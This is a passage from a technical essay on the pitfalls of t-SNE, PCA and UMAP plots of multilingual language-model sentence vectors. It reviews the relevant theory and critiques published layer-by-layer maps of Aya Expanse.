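| Perplexity | Layer with fully separate languages | Layer with fully mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The few most similar sentences in the same language | The few closest translations, perhaps from related languages |
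| 30 | More sentences in the same language | Roughly the full set of translations |
| 50 | Still only the same language | All the translations and some sentences with other meanings |

At a perplexity of 5, the map shows which versions of a sentence are closest to it. In a fully mixed layer, the translations of one sentence might split into several small groups, such as one for Danish, Swedish and German. At 30, all 31 versions would tend to form a single cluster, giving 997 clusters in all. At 50, a sentence's 30 translations cannot account for the full perplexity, because equal affinities to all of them give only 30. Some of the affinity must go to sentences with other meanings, which would often come from the same news or travel article.

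Kobak and Berens explain that common t-SNE programs save time by computing affinities only for each point's nearest neighbours and setting the rest to zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity. At a perplexity of 5, a sentence is therefore attracted only to its 15 nearest neighbours and to any sentences that have it among their own 15. At most half of its translations can be among its 15 nearest neighbours, however closely the model aligns them.

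Real layers lie between the two extremes, where the choice of perplexity can change the conclusion. Suppose that the 12 closest neighbours of each sentence are translations and the next 100 are sentences in its own language. A map with a perplexity of 5 would show mixed languages, but at 50 most of each neighbourhood would come from one language, and language groups would probably appear. Reversing the order of the neighbours would reverse the result. Trying several values is worthwhile in a middle layer, but it is a weak test in a layer with well-separated languages, because every value from 5 to 50 covers only sentences in the same language.

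None of these values is suited to showing which languages are close to each other. Kobak and Berens suggest 1% of the number of points as a large perplexity, which would be 309 here. *ProjectionPathExplorer* (2020), which describes a tool for plotting sequences of decisions such as game moves, found that pictures often changed little once the perplexity exceeded the square root of the number of points, here about 176. Both values are well below 996, the perplexity above which every sentence must have neighbours in other languages even if the languages are fully separate.

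Maps made with larger perplexities show less detail and take longer to compute. *Preserving global structure*, a guide to the Python implementation openTSNE, describes the choice as a trade-off between local and global structure and compares maps at perplexities of 30 and 500. As a compromise, Kobak and Berens averaged the affinities from two perplexities, 30 and 1% of the number of points.

### Starting positions and random seeds

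The loss has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. The starting positions largely determine which minimum the algorithm reaches. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions in a tiny cloud around the centre. A number called the random seed determines these positions, so the same seed normally reproduces the same map, and another seed may give a different one.

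Kobak and Berens measured the effect on 15,500 artificial points in 15 groups, which belonged to three larger classes. Default t-SNE with a random start showed all 15 groups but placed the isolated ones almost arbitrarily. On average, only 23% of a group's four nearest groups in the original data were also among its four nearest on the map. A PCA plot preserved all of these neighbors but hid the structure within the classes.

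They found the same problem in 23,822 cells from the mouse brain, a data set about the same size as the one from Aya Expanse. The map split excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells into many islands, and mixed islands of different types together. On a map of languages, the equivalent would be Slavic languages scattered among Indian ones, even though the two families are well separated in the model.

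The usual remedy is to start from the first two principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Kobak and Berens shrink these coordinates to a tiny size, because the optimisation can fail if the points start too far apart. In their tests this start improved the arrangement of the groups and preserved just as many nearest neighbours. The picture also no longer depends on the seed. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman stress that t-SNE with this start is still the same algorithm and loss.

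A PCA start gives t-SNE only the information in the first two principal components. In mouse retina data, Kobak and Berens saw some rare but very distinct cell types end up in the middle of the map because they had too few cells to influence the components much. In the 31-language data, every language has equal weight, but an isolated language still makes up only 3% of the points. The very large values in some hidden states could be a bigger problem. If they dominate the first component, the map may start with the sentences sorted by token count.

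Some structures are more sensitive to the seed than others. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. With a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. With a perplexity of 50, all five maps looked the same apart from rotation and reflection. If a random start is unavoidable, comparing several runs shows which features of a map persist. Their losses are comparable only if the runs use the same data and perplexity, because changing either changes the affinities the map is fitted to.

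### PCA before t-SNE, and the number of sentences

PCA can also shorten the vectors before t-SNE runs. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 dimensions, which sped up the calculation and removed some noise. Kobak and Berens reduced theirs to 50 and found that this had little effect on the maps.

It is unclear whether this holds for language models. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that the step can alter the result if it discards a large share of the variance. In their examples, the first two components held 49.1% of the variance in the preprocessed mouse brain data, but less than 7% in a language model's vectors for Wikipedia paragraphs.

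Reducing the vectors to 30 dimensions is particularly risky with parallel data. The offsets of 31 languages can occupy up to 30 dimensions, so if they were the largest source of variation at some layer, the reduction could keep the differences between languages and discard most of the differences in meaning. The languages would then look more separate than they are in the full space. Readers could judge this from a map made without the reduction, or at least from a statement of how much variance it kept.

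The number of sentences affects both t-SNE's speed and the picture it produces. The original algorithm compares every pair of sentences, which means about 478 million pairs for 30,907 sentences. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it impractical for many more than 10,000 points. Faster versions approximate the repulsion between points, for example by treating a distant group of points as one, and can handle this data set easily.

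Researchers who want a smaller sample should draw whole sets of translations, because a random tenth of all the points would leave each sentence with only about three of its 30 translations. Choosing 100 of the 997 meanings keeps all 30, but reduces the number of other sentences in the same language from 996 to 99. Translations will then tend to make up more of each sentence's nearest neighbours, which makes the languages look more mixed. Two maps with different numbers of sentences per language can therefore differ even if the model and the layer are the same.

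Perplexity also has to change with the number of points. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points each, two of them close together and one farther away. A plot with a perplexity of 50 showed these distances well. When they increased each cluster to 200 points, no perplexity they tried showed the distances well.

### Comparing maps of separate layers

Papers often print maps of an early, a middle and a late layer side by side. If each map comes from a separate run, a language's position on the page means nothing. The loss depends only on the distances between points, so rotating, reflecting or shifting a map doesn't change it. Kobak and Berens turned one of their maps by 90 degrees and flipped it because they preferred how it looked. Since a map's orientation and position are arbitrary, de Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving out tick marks and axis labels such as "t-SNE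 1".

So if Hindi is at the top left of the map for layer 0 and at the bottom right for layer 16, the change in position is not meaningful. Rotating one map to fit the other would only partly fix this, because with random starts, separate groups can also end up in different places relative to each other.

Initializing t-SNE with PCA at every layer makes the maps more alike. *ProjectionPathExplorer* reports that this made several t-SNE maps much easier to compare, even across perplexities. But each layer has its own principal components. The first component might separate scripts at layer 0 and reflect the topic of the sentence at layer 16. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so two otherwise identical starting layouts can be mirror images unless the researcher fixes the signs by a rule.

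Every layer has a vector for each sentence, so the finished map of one layer, shrunk to a tiny size, can provide the starting positions for the next. Kobak and Berens did something similar with two collections of mouse brain cells. They first mapped 1,679 cells from an older study. Then they placed each of 19,366 newer cells at the median position of its ten most similar older cells, and ran t-SNE again from there. The two maps had the same general layout, so they could see which groups had merged or split. Layers of one model don't need the matching step, because each sentence can start from its own position in the previous layer's map.

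A drawback of this method is that a group tends to stay where it started when the data don't determine its position. A language may therefore keep its place from layer 0 to layer 32 because of the starting positions, even if its hidden states have changed completely. Running the sequence backwards, from the last layer to the first, would be a simple check, since movements that appear in only one direction probably come from the method.

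Another option is to put all the vectors into a single run. In *Characterization of CD34+ Cells from Patients with Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, researchers merged the cells of all patients before running t-SNE, so that they all lay on the same map. This is less useful for comparing different layers of a model. Their vectors can differ greatly in length and direction, so each layer would probably form its own island, and the islands would be no easier to compare than separate maps. A joint run makes more sense for comparing the same layer before and after further training, if the training has changed the vectors only moderately.

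### What PCA and UMAP try to keep

To make a flat picture, PCA projects all the vectors onto the two fixed directions that keep as much of the variance as possible. Large differences affect the result most, and the axes have a definite meaning. The result does not depend on a perplexity or a seed. However, points that overlap on the first two components may be far apart on the third. De Bodt and colleagues found such a case in genetic data from 26 human populations, where the first two components accounted for only 5.8% of the variance. Two languages can overlap for the same reason on PCA plots such as those that Tezuka and Inoue drew.

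UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is much closer to t-SNE. It also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but its attraction is stronger relative to its repulsion, so its clusters are tighter. Kobak and Berens found that it behaves roughly like t-SNE with an exaggeration factor of about 4 throughout the run.

De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries. The PCA plot was a blur. Across their four data sets, t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours, and PCA was among the best at preserving the overall pattern of distances. t-SNE is therefore better than PCA for checking whether sentences lie next to their translations, while PCA is better for showing which groups of languages are far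 apart.

Much of UMAP's reputation for preserving the large-scale arrangement better than t-SNE comes from its starting positions. By default, UMAP starts from a layout calculated from the network of nearest neighbours, while t-SNE has traditionally started at random. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which the two methods did equally badly when both started at random and equally well when both had an informative start.

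*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) argues that UMAP's usual starting positions are already close to the best solution of a simplified version of its loss. The later steps mainly adjust local details and cannot recover a large-scale arrangement that was missing at the start. So if a UMAP map and a t-SNE map of the same layer place the language families differently, the first thing to check is whether both runs began from the same positions.

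## What a t-SNE plot keeps and what it distorts

If the sentence vectors at some layer form groups that are far enough apart, t-SNE draws them as separate groups. Linderman and Steinerberger proved this in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, and Arora, Hu and Kothari proved a more general version in *An analysis of the t-SNE algorithm for data visualization* (2018). Both proofs depend on conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander restated these conditions and checked them on real data in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021).

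Linderman and Steinerberger's main condition is about affinities. Any two points in the same cluster must satisfy

$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,N\,m}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $m$ is the size of the cluster. If every point spread its affinity evenly over its own cluster, each pair would have about $1/(Nm)$, so the condition asks for a tenth of that even share. Maps of languages can easily miss it. At a perplexity of 30, common programs compute affinities to only 90 neighbours per sentence, so at most 18% of the pairs within a language of 997 sentences can have any affinity, and at least 82% fail the condition.

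Arora and colleagues require clusters that are roughly round and far apart. Each cluster has a radius, and every point must lie within that distance of at least 51% of the cluster's other points. The distance between points in different clusters must exceed this radius multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of points and a constant, $\gamma$. For 30,907 sentences and $\gamma = 1$, the factor is about 3.4. Setting $\gamma = 0.1$ lowers it to 1.4, but then no two sentences in a language may be closer than 95% of the radius, so each sentence would have to be almost equally far from most of the others.

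Yang and colleagues found violations of the conditions in every data set they checked, including the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an example. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE often still shows clusters when they aren't met, but the guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

It also holds in only one direction, from clusters in the data to clusters on the map. A reader of a published map needs the reverse, because they have to infer from its clusters what the vectors are like.

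### Adding a constant to every squared distance

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show that the strength of the clusters in a t-SNE plot can't be used to infer how strongly the original data are clustered. Their argument starts from a property of the affinities, which are t-SNE's measure of how similar two points are.

The worked example in the previous section had neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, with $2\sigma^2 = 4$. Adding 100 to each gives 101, 104 and 109. The affinity of the nearest neighbour is now

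$$\frac{e^{-101/4}}{e^{-101/4}+e^{-104/4}+e^{-109/4}} = \frac{e^{-25}\,e^{-1/4}}{e^{-25}\left(e^{-1/4}+e^{-1}+e^{-9/4}\right)} = 0.62$$

The factor $e^{-25}$ cancels, so the three affinities are still 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08, and the perplexity is unchanged. But the distances are now 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the farthest neighbour is only about 4% farther away than the nearest, where before it was three times as far. Since t-SNE fits the map to the affinities, the same maps are solutions for both sets of distances.

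One can add the same amount to every squared distance by giving each point a dimension of its own, in which it has the value $\sqrt{50}$ and all other points have 0. Any two points then differ in two extra dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Hidden states have no such dimensions, but independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to the squared distance of every pair. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, while the t-SNE map hardly changed.

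The silhouette score measures what gets lost. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all points. A score near 1 means compact clusters far apart, and 0 means hardly any separation. In the toy example with two English and two French sentences, $a$ is 2 and $b$ is about 3.30, so the score by language is 0.39. If all squared distances grow by 100, $a$ becomes 10.20 and $b$ becomes 10.54, and the score falls to 0.03.

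Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set, there is another with half the silhouette score, or a hundredth of it, for which t-SNE has exactly the same solutions at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score barely above 0. They also built such a counterpart to a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, and the two maps were hard to tell apart.

The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. Clean islands for 31 languages are therefore good evidence that a sentence's nearest neighbours are in its own language, but they do not show whether those neighbours are closer by a factor of three or by 1%. For the same reason, equally clean islands at layers 0 and 32 do not show that the languages are equally far apart at both layers.

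The property holds exactly only if t-SNE receives the full vectors. With a PCA step first, the maps were no longer identical, but data with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps. UMAP behaved much like t-SNE on the blood cell data, although some clusters changed position.

This may be an advantage. Bergam and colleagues mention earlier work in which the same property helped to filter out high-dimensional noise. A t-SNE map may reveal a small but consistent difference between Danish and Swedish that variation among individual sentences would otherwise hide. The map is then useful for detecting the difference, but not for judging its size.

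### Nearly equal distances

When all the points are almost equally far apart, tiny differences in distance determine the whole t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at a distance of exactly 1 from each other and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced very different maps. The researchers also prove that every map t-SNE can produce can come from such nearly equidistant points, however small the permitted changes.

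Vectors from language models may well be close to this situation. In the collection of Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, the distances between paragraphs tended to all be similar. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce every distance, gave a fuzzy picture without useful structure.

However, Bergam and colleagues chose their changes to get particular maps. Random errors could also make points clump together, but they would not sort the clumps by language, because t-SNE never receives the language labels. If an island contains only 997 Telugu sentences, those sentences have something in common, but it could be small and uninteresting. For example, a slight effect of token count could be enough to create a separate island if it shifted every Telugu sentence in the same way.

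### Inserted points and outliers

Adding a single point can make clusters in a t-SNE plot disappear. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

This happens because many points in high-dimensional space can all be at a distance of 1 from each other, while their mean is only about 0.71 from each of them. A point added at the mean is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes much of their affinity, leaving less for the members of their own cluster. The effect is stronger at low perplexity. At a perplexity of 1, the added point gets all the affinity, and data with a silhouette score of 0.42 become indistinguishable from data with no clusters. The attack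 also worked with 5,000 points. UMAP reacted less to a single point, but several points could change its clusters considerably.

A researcher who wants to mark the centroid of each language could accidentally distort the map by adding the 31 centroids to the sentence vectors before running t-SNE. Since centroids are averages, they may be closer to many sentences than those sentences are to each other. It is safer to run t-SNE on the sentences alone and mark the middle of each language on the finished map. Very long sentences might have a weaker effect of the same kind, since their token means lie closer to the common mean.

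Bergam and colleagues tested how added points affect a t-SNE map of 2,225 BBC News articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. The language model RoBERTa had turned each article into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers first added 220 points, about 10% of the data, which they made by averaging the centre of a large cluster with ten random articles. These points connected otherwise separate topics and could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the map. The researchers then replaced these points with 1,100 outliers, about 50% of the data, placed far from all the articles. The outliers did not weaken the clusters on the map.

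t-SNE hides outliers, since even the remotest point keeps its full share of affinity. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large data sets, the gap between a lone point and the rest of the map can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice they seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times the width, and some outliers ended up in the middle of other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, whereas t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary ones. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often put them at the edges.

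The outliers in the BBC experiment pointed in random directions, so they were even farther from each other than from the articles. The sentences of a language far from all the others would probably share a direction and remain each other's neighbours. They would form an ordinary cluster on the map, and its distance from the other clusters would mean nothing. Wilie and colleagues report languages outside the overlapping region at layer 16 of Aya Expanse, but the map alone cannot show whether those languages are slightly or extremely remote.

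### Clusters that go missing

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Yang and colleagues present five data sets in which most strong affinities lie within known groups, yet the map shows no recognisable groups. They range from 58,000 records from a space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. Three of the maps looked like a single diamond broken into many small pieces, one like a ball and one like a hairball.

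Changing the settings did not reveal the main groups in the three smallest data sets. Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, changed the shape of the curve that t-SNE uses in the plane, and switched to two other optimisation methods. One of these methods sets the learning rate automatically, so a learning rate that was too low for so many points is an unlikely explanation for the failure on these three data sets.

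They then compared t-SNE with their own method, stochastic cluster embedding, which showed the groups clearly. Its maps had a higher t-SNE loss than the t-SNE maps did, so finding a better minimum of that loss would not have helped. The loss rewards keeping close neighbours together, and it can be low even when a large group is scattered over the map in many pieces.

So if the plot of a middle layer shows many small mixed clusters, they might be sets of translations or fragments of languages that t-SNE failed to keep together. Colouring the points by sentence instead of language would help distinguish the two.

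van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a more direct test. They examine the affinities before t-SNE draws anything. The precision of a point is the share of its affinity that goes to points with the same label, and its recall is the fraction of all points with that label to which it has a connection. If two neighbours with affinities of 0.62 and 0.29 are in the same language as the point and a third with 0.08 is not, the precision is 0.92.

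If Telugu sentences have a precision near 1 but the map scatters them among other languages, t-SNE introduced the scattering. If their precision is low, their neighbourhoods were already mixed in t-SNE's input, and it could not have drawn a separate Telugu cluster. With 31 languages of equal size, random neighbours would give a precision of about 0.03. Recall is less useful here because a sentence with 90 neighbours cannot be connected to most of the 996 others in its language.

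### What a plane has no room for

Some of these losses would occur with any method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions a picture needs to keep neighbours close and everything else apart. They treat the data as a graph, with a link between any two points that count as neighbours. A picture preserves the graph if, for some distance $r$, all neighbours are closer than $r$ and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could identify every pair of neighbours from the picture. With a smaller $\alpha$, some points that are not neighbours can be closer together than some that are.

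For example, suppose an English sentence is a neighbour of all 30 of its translations, but the translations are not neighbours of each other. This could happen in FLORES, where translators worked from the English version. In a plane, at most five points can be closer than $r$ to the English sentence and still be at least $r$ apart. Each of the other 25 translations must therefore be placed too far from the English sentence or too close to another translation.

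Snoeck and colleagues prove that for the vast majority of graphs with $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows with $\log n$, even if $\alpha$ is well below 1. In ordinary Euclidean space with $\alpha = 1$, the number needed is at least about $n/15$, or roughly 2,060 dimensions for 30,907 sentences.

These figures apply to the majority of all graphs, but a typical graph links every point to about half of the others and so looks nothing like a list of nearest neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues also cover sparse graphs, in which each point has the same small number of neighbours. The number of dimensions needed for these grows more slowly, roughly as $\log n / \log\log n$. For about 31,000 points with ten neighbours each, their formula gives a minimum of only 1.7 dimensions, which does not rule out a plane. The theorem shows that flat pictures must fail for most sparse graphs once there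 are enough points, but how much a particular map of 31 languages has lost has to be measured.

Even when clusters are strong, a map can show the right groups of languages and still place the wrong sentences next to each other inside them. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs in which links are more common within clusters than between them. If every pair within a cluster is linked and the picture may be slightly imprecise, the number of dimensions needed depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. If the picture must leave a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours, the number needed again grows with $\log n$, however strong the clusters are. This is compatible with the guarantee by Arora and colleagues, which covers only whole clusters.

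### The dispute over two-dimensional plots

Most of the debate over whether to use such maps at all has been in biology, where researchers use them to display cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They call the maps "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses" and recommend methods aimed at specific hypotheses.

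"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" compares PCA, t-SNE and UMAP with an elephant-shaped map made by Picasso, a neural network that fits data to any chosen outline. Using three sets of cells, the paper measures how well each map preserves the distances between the centres of cell types and the spread within each type. PCA did best, and the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

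Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected to the measures. Both of them reward maps for preserving distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to do. The reply adds measures of neighbourhoods, based on the ten nearest neighbours of each cell:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the map that have the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
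| Original nearest neighbours that are still neighbours on the map | above 15%, below 40% | below 5% |

The two rows together show that a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE map are nearly always of the right type, but most of them are not its actual nearest neighbours. If the same holds for hidden states, a map may show fairly reliably which language group a sentence belongs to, but not whether a particular French sentence is next to its English translation.

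The cell types in this comparison came from clustering the same data, which might favour maps that emphasise clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore also simulated cells with known types. Only t-SNE and UMAP separated those types, so the main result does not depend on the labels from clustering.

Lause and colleagues also found that the t-SNE and UMAP maps had much higher silhouette scores than the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in high-dimensional space are a poor guide, and that preserving them may be undesirable. But Bergam and colleagues proved that a map can look much more clustered than the data it comes from, so the higher scores may reflect exaggeration by the maps. Both explanations can be true of the same map. The known types in the simulation show that the clusters were real, and the higher score shows that the map made them look more distinct.

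Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances and that researchers should not use them for further calculations. Unlike Chari and Pachter, they consider the maps useful for exploration, provided that researchers then use the original data to test what they see in the maps.

De Bodt and colleagues take the same position in their review. (Kobak is an author of both papers, so the papers are not independent.) They compare these maps to microscopes, which can reveal things nobody was looking for. For example, some of them came across clusters of retracted papers when they mapped a large collection of abstracts. They point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although they also require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more. But they write that a two-dimensional map "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements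 about the data".

In their genetic example, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, a sentence that mixes Hindi and English could end up in the Hindi cluster, with nothing in the plot to show that it is mixed.

This position seems right for the study of language models. A t-SNE map is a reasonable way to notice that Telugu appears to behave differently from Hindi at layer 16, but confirming the difference requires a measurement in the full space.

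### How often papers misread the plots

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contained such plots. Of these, 46 (65%) compared several clusters with each other, and 34 (48%) gave meaning to whole regions, axes or quadrants of the plot. Only 5 discussed outliers.

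These figures are not error rates, since most of the papers used PCA, for which such readings are much less risky than for t-SNE. Cashman and colleagues describe misinterpretation as common and mention papers that interpreted distances between clusters although the method did not preserve them, but they do not count how many papers made such mistakes. They also excluded computer science, so their survey gives no direct evidence about papers on language models.

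Cashman and colleagues' findings on how researchers use the plots may carry over better to work on multilingual models. Researchers most commonly took visible separation between known groups as confirmation that the groups differ in the data. Papers on multilingual models often do the same when they colour a plot by language and point to the separate clusters. Cashman and colleagues suggest testing for such differences by training a classifier on the full data, since it can use information that a two-dimensional plot discards.

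### What each feature of a map permits

| Visible feature | What one may infer about the languages | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| One island per language | Most sentences have their nearest neighbours in their own language. The strength of the separation remains unknown. | Count neighbours by language in the full space, and compute the silhouette score there. |
| Languages overlap | They may share neighbours. They may also be separate in the full space and overlap only in the drawing. | Compute the precision of the affinities, then count neighbours by language in the full space. |
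| A wide or narrow gap between islands | Nothing about how far apart the languages are. | Measure the distances between centroids in the full space. |
| A large or small island | Nothing about how varied the sentences of a language are. | Measure the average distance of its sentences from their centroid. |
| A lone point | The sentence may be unusual, or it may have got stuck during the optimisation. The absence of lone points does not rule out outliers. | Read the sentence, repeat the run with another seed, and measure the distance to its nearest neighbours in the full space. |

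Because t-SNE sets a separate neighborhood width for each point, Thai and Danish clusters could appear similar in size even if the Thai sentences covered a region ten times as wide in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026), which presents software for displaying such distortions, notes that t-SNE and UMAP are known to lose differences in density and exaggerate differences between clusters.

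Overlap calls for more caution than islands do. t-SNE is not given language labels, so it is very unlikely to sort thousands of points by language unless their vectors differ. Overlap can more easily arise by accident, through missing clusters, badly placed extra points or a lack of room in the plane. This caution applies to the three-stage picture, since its evidence for mixing in the middle layers is overlap.

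### Controls to publish with a plot

The most useful single number is the fraction of neighbours preserved, which is the average share of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its ten nearest on the map. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting a measure like this whenever a paper's argument relies heavily on a map. With 30,907 sentences, a random arrangement would preserve about 0.03% of neighbours. A result of 20% would be far better than chance, but on average eight of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours on the map would still not be among its ten nearest in the full space.

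The fraction should be reported separately for each layer. If it were 35% at layers 0 and 32 but 10% at layer 16, some of the overlap at layer 16 could be distortion from t-SNE. Reporting it by language would also show whether the plot distorts some languages more than others. If PCA shortened the vectors before t-SNE, the comparison should use the original vectors, because otherwise the fraction won't reflect what PCA removed.

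Maps from several random seeds are worth adding, but they cannot show whether t-SNE has exaggerated the clusters, because every run fits the same affinities. Ten maps could all show the same distinct clusters even if the languages are barely separate in the original data.

Synthetic data with a known structure can help show how t-SNE distorts the distances between languages. One option is to take the real sentence vectors, subtract each language's centroid, and then add back 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the difference between the centroids. If the languages already form complete islands at 10%, then complete islands on the real map are weak evidence of how large the language offsets are. The map at 0% may still show some islands, since languages can differ in more than their means.

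Another option is an impostor like the one for the blood cells. Bergam and colleagues give a recipe:

1. Compute the squared distances between all pairs of points.
2. Multiply them by a number small enough that the largest becomes, say, 0.01.
3. Add 1 to every squared distance between two different points.
4. Use classical multidimensional scaling to find vectors with these distances.

All the squared distances then lie between 1 and 1.01, but t-SNE has the same solutions. A table of distances for 30,907 sentences would have 955 million entries, so using 100 meanings in all 31 languages, for a total of 3,100 points, is more practical. Printing the impostor's map next to the real one would show readers that the width of the gaps means little.

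A paper should also state its t-SNE settings. Cashman and colleagues found that authors usually named their software but not optional settings such as the perplexity, so readers cannot tell whether the authors tried several values and kept the most attractive map. De Bodt and colleagues ask authors to report software versions, all parameters and the range of values tried, and to include alternative maps in a supplement.

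If a program draws the points one language at a time, the last language covers the others, and a thoroughly mixed region can look as if it belonged to a single language. De Bodt and colleagues suggest drawing small, partly transparent points in random order.

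## Reading the published plots layer by layer

Wilie and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of six language models. The main maps cover 31 languages in Aya Expanse 8B at layers 0, 16 and 32, with a perplexity of 15. Each map starts from sentence vectors, but they draw conclusions about whole languages. They print high-resource languages in bold and discuss "language centers" as well as clusters. They do not explain how they placed the centers, or how close two languages have to be to count as overlapping.

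Two languages' centres can coincide even if their sentences are far apart. Suppose t-SNE splits the French sentences into two equal fragments, one around (−4, 0) and the other around (4, 0), and places all the Chinese sentences around (0, 0). Both centres are then at about (0, 0), although no French sentence is near a Chinese one. It is safer to judge overlap from the sentences and use the centres only to find each language on the map.

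### Aya Expanse at layers 0, 16 and 32

At layers 0 and 32, most languages have their own area. Wilie and colleagues report minimal overlap and describe the languages as grouped by resource level and linguistic features. One exception is Japanese, which overlaps with Chinese at layer 0. This is plausible for averages of token vectors, since many Japanese words are written with Chinese characters.

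At layer 16, languages overlap much more, including across families and regions. English and Russian overlap with Indonesian, and Chinese overlaps with French. Most of the overlapping languages are high-resource, but some are low-resource, and the researchers often attribute those overlaps to region. Other languages stay outside the overlaps, but the researchers do not name them when discussing the maps.

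A t-SNE plot can't show whether languages group together because of resource level, region or some other property. Six of the 13 low-resource languages (Balinese, Banjar, Javanese, Minangkabau, Sundanese and Tagalog) are Austronesian languages of Southeast Asia written in Latin script. If they appear close together, the reason could be their resource level, language family, region or script.

In the maps of layers 0 and 32, most sentences have their nearest neighbours in their own language. At layer 16, t-SNE no longer separates a group of mostly high-resource languages from one another. The maps alone do not show whether an English sentence in that group lies next to its Indonesian translation or next to some other Indonesian sentence, because the colours mark only the language.

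### The same layers at four perplexities

Wilie and colleagues repeated the three Aya maps at perplexities of 5, 30 and 50. They describe the differences from the main maps as follows:

| Perplexity | Layer 0 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No change reported | Danish, Swedish and Ukrainian join the overlap | Bengali also overlaps with Sinhala, and Czech with Polish |
| 15 (main maps) | Japanese overlaps with Chinese | Mainly high-resource languages overlap | Minimal overlap |
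| 30 | No overlap at all | Danish, Swedish and Ukrainian join | No change reported |
| 50 | German overlaps with English, and Japanese no longer with Chinese | Danish, Swedish and Ukrainian join, and Yue Chinese drops out | No change reported |

The broad pattern is the same at all four values. Languages overlap little at layers 0 and 32 and much more at layer 16. The overlap at layer 16 mainly involves high-resource languages, and some languages always remain outside it.

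The details are less stable. At layer 0, Japanese and Chinese overlap at a perplexity of 15, no languages overlap at 30, and German and English overlap at 50. Both pairs have an obvious reason to be close in a layer that contains only token vectors, since the languages in each pair share part of their writing system. But someone looking for the closest languages at layer 0 would get a different answer from each map.

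Danish, Swedish and Ukrainian are part of the middle overlap at perplexities 5, 30 and 50, but not at 15, the perplexity of the main map. If the size of the neighbourhood decided whether they overlap, we would expect them to join or leave only once as the perplexity rises, not to leave and then return. Perhaps they lie at the edge of the overlap, where small differences between runs can move them in or out. Wilie and colleagues do not report repeating a map with another random seed, so we cannot separate the effect of perplexity from ordinary variation between runs.

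The absence of Ukrainian from the main map is particularly surprising because Russian is in the overlap, and the two are the most similar pair in Aya Expanse by the researchers' own neuron-by-neuron correlations. Both results can be right, since a constant shift between two languages doesn't affect their correlation. Still, the gap on the main map is weak evidence that the model treats the two languages very differently.

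### From overlap on the map to closeness in the model

Wilie and colleagues argue that because t-SNE retains local neighbourhoods, "overlaps in this 2D space imply closeness in the original high-dimensional space". The premise is roughly right, but it means that sentences close in the full space tend to be close on the map, while the argument needs sentences close on the map to be close in the full space.

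The premise does support drawing conclusions from separation, so the maps of layers 0 and 32 are better evidence than the map of layer 16, even though the main claim depends on layer 16.

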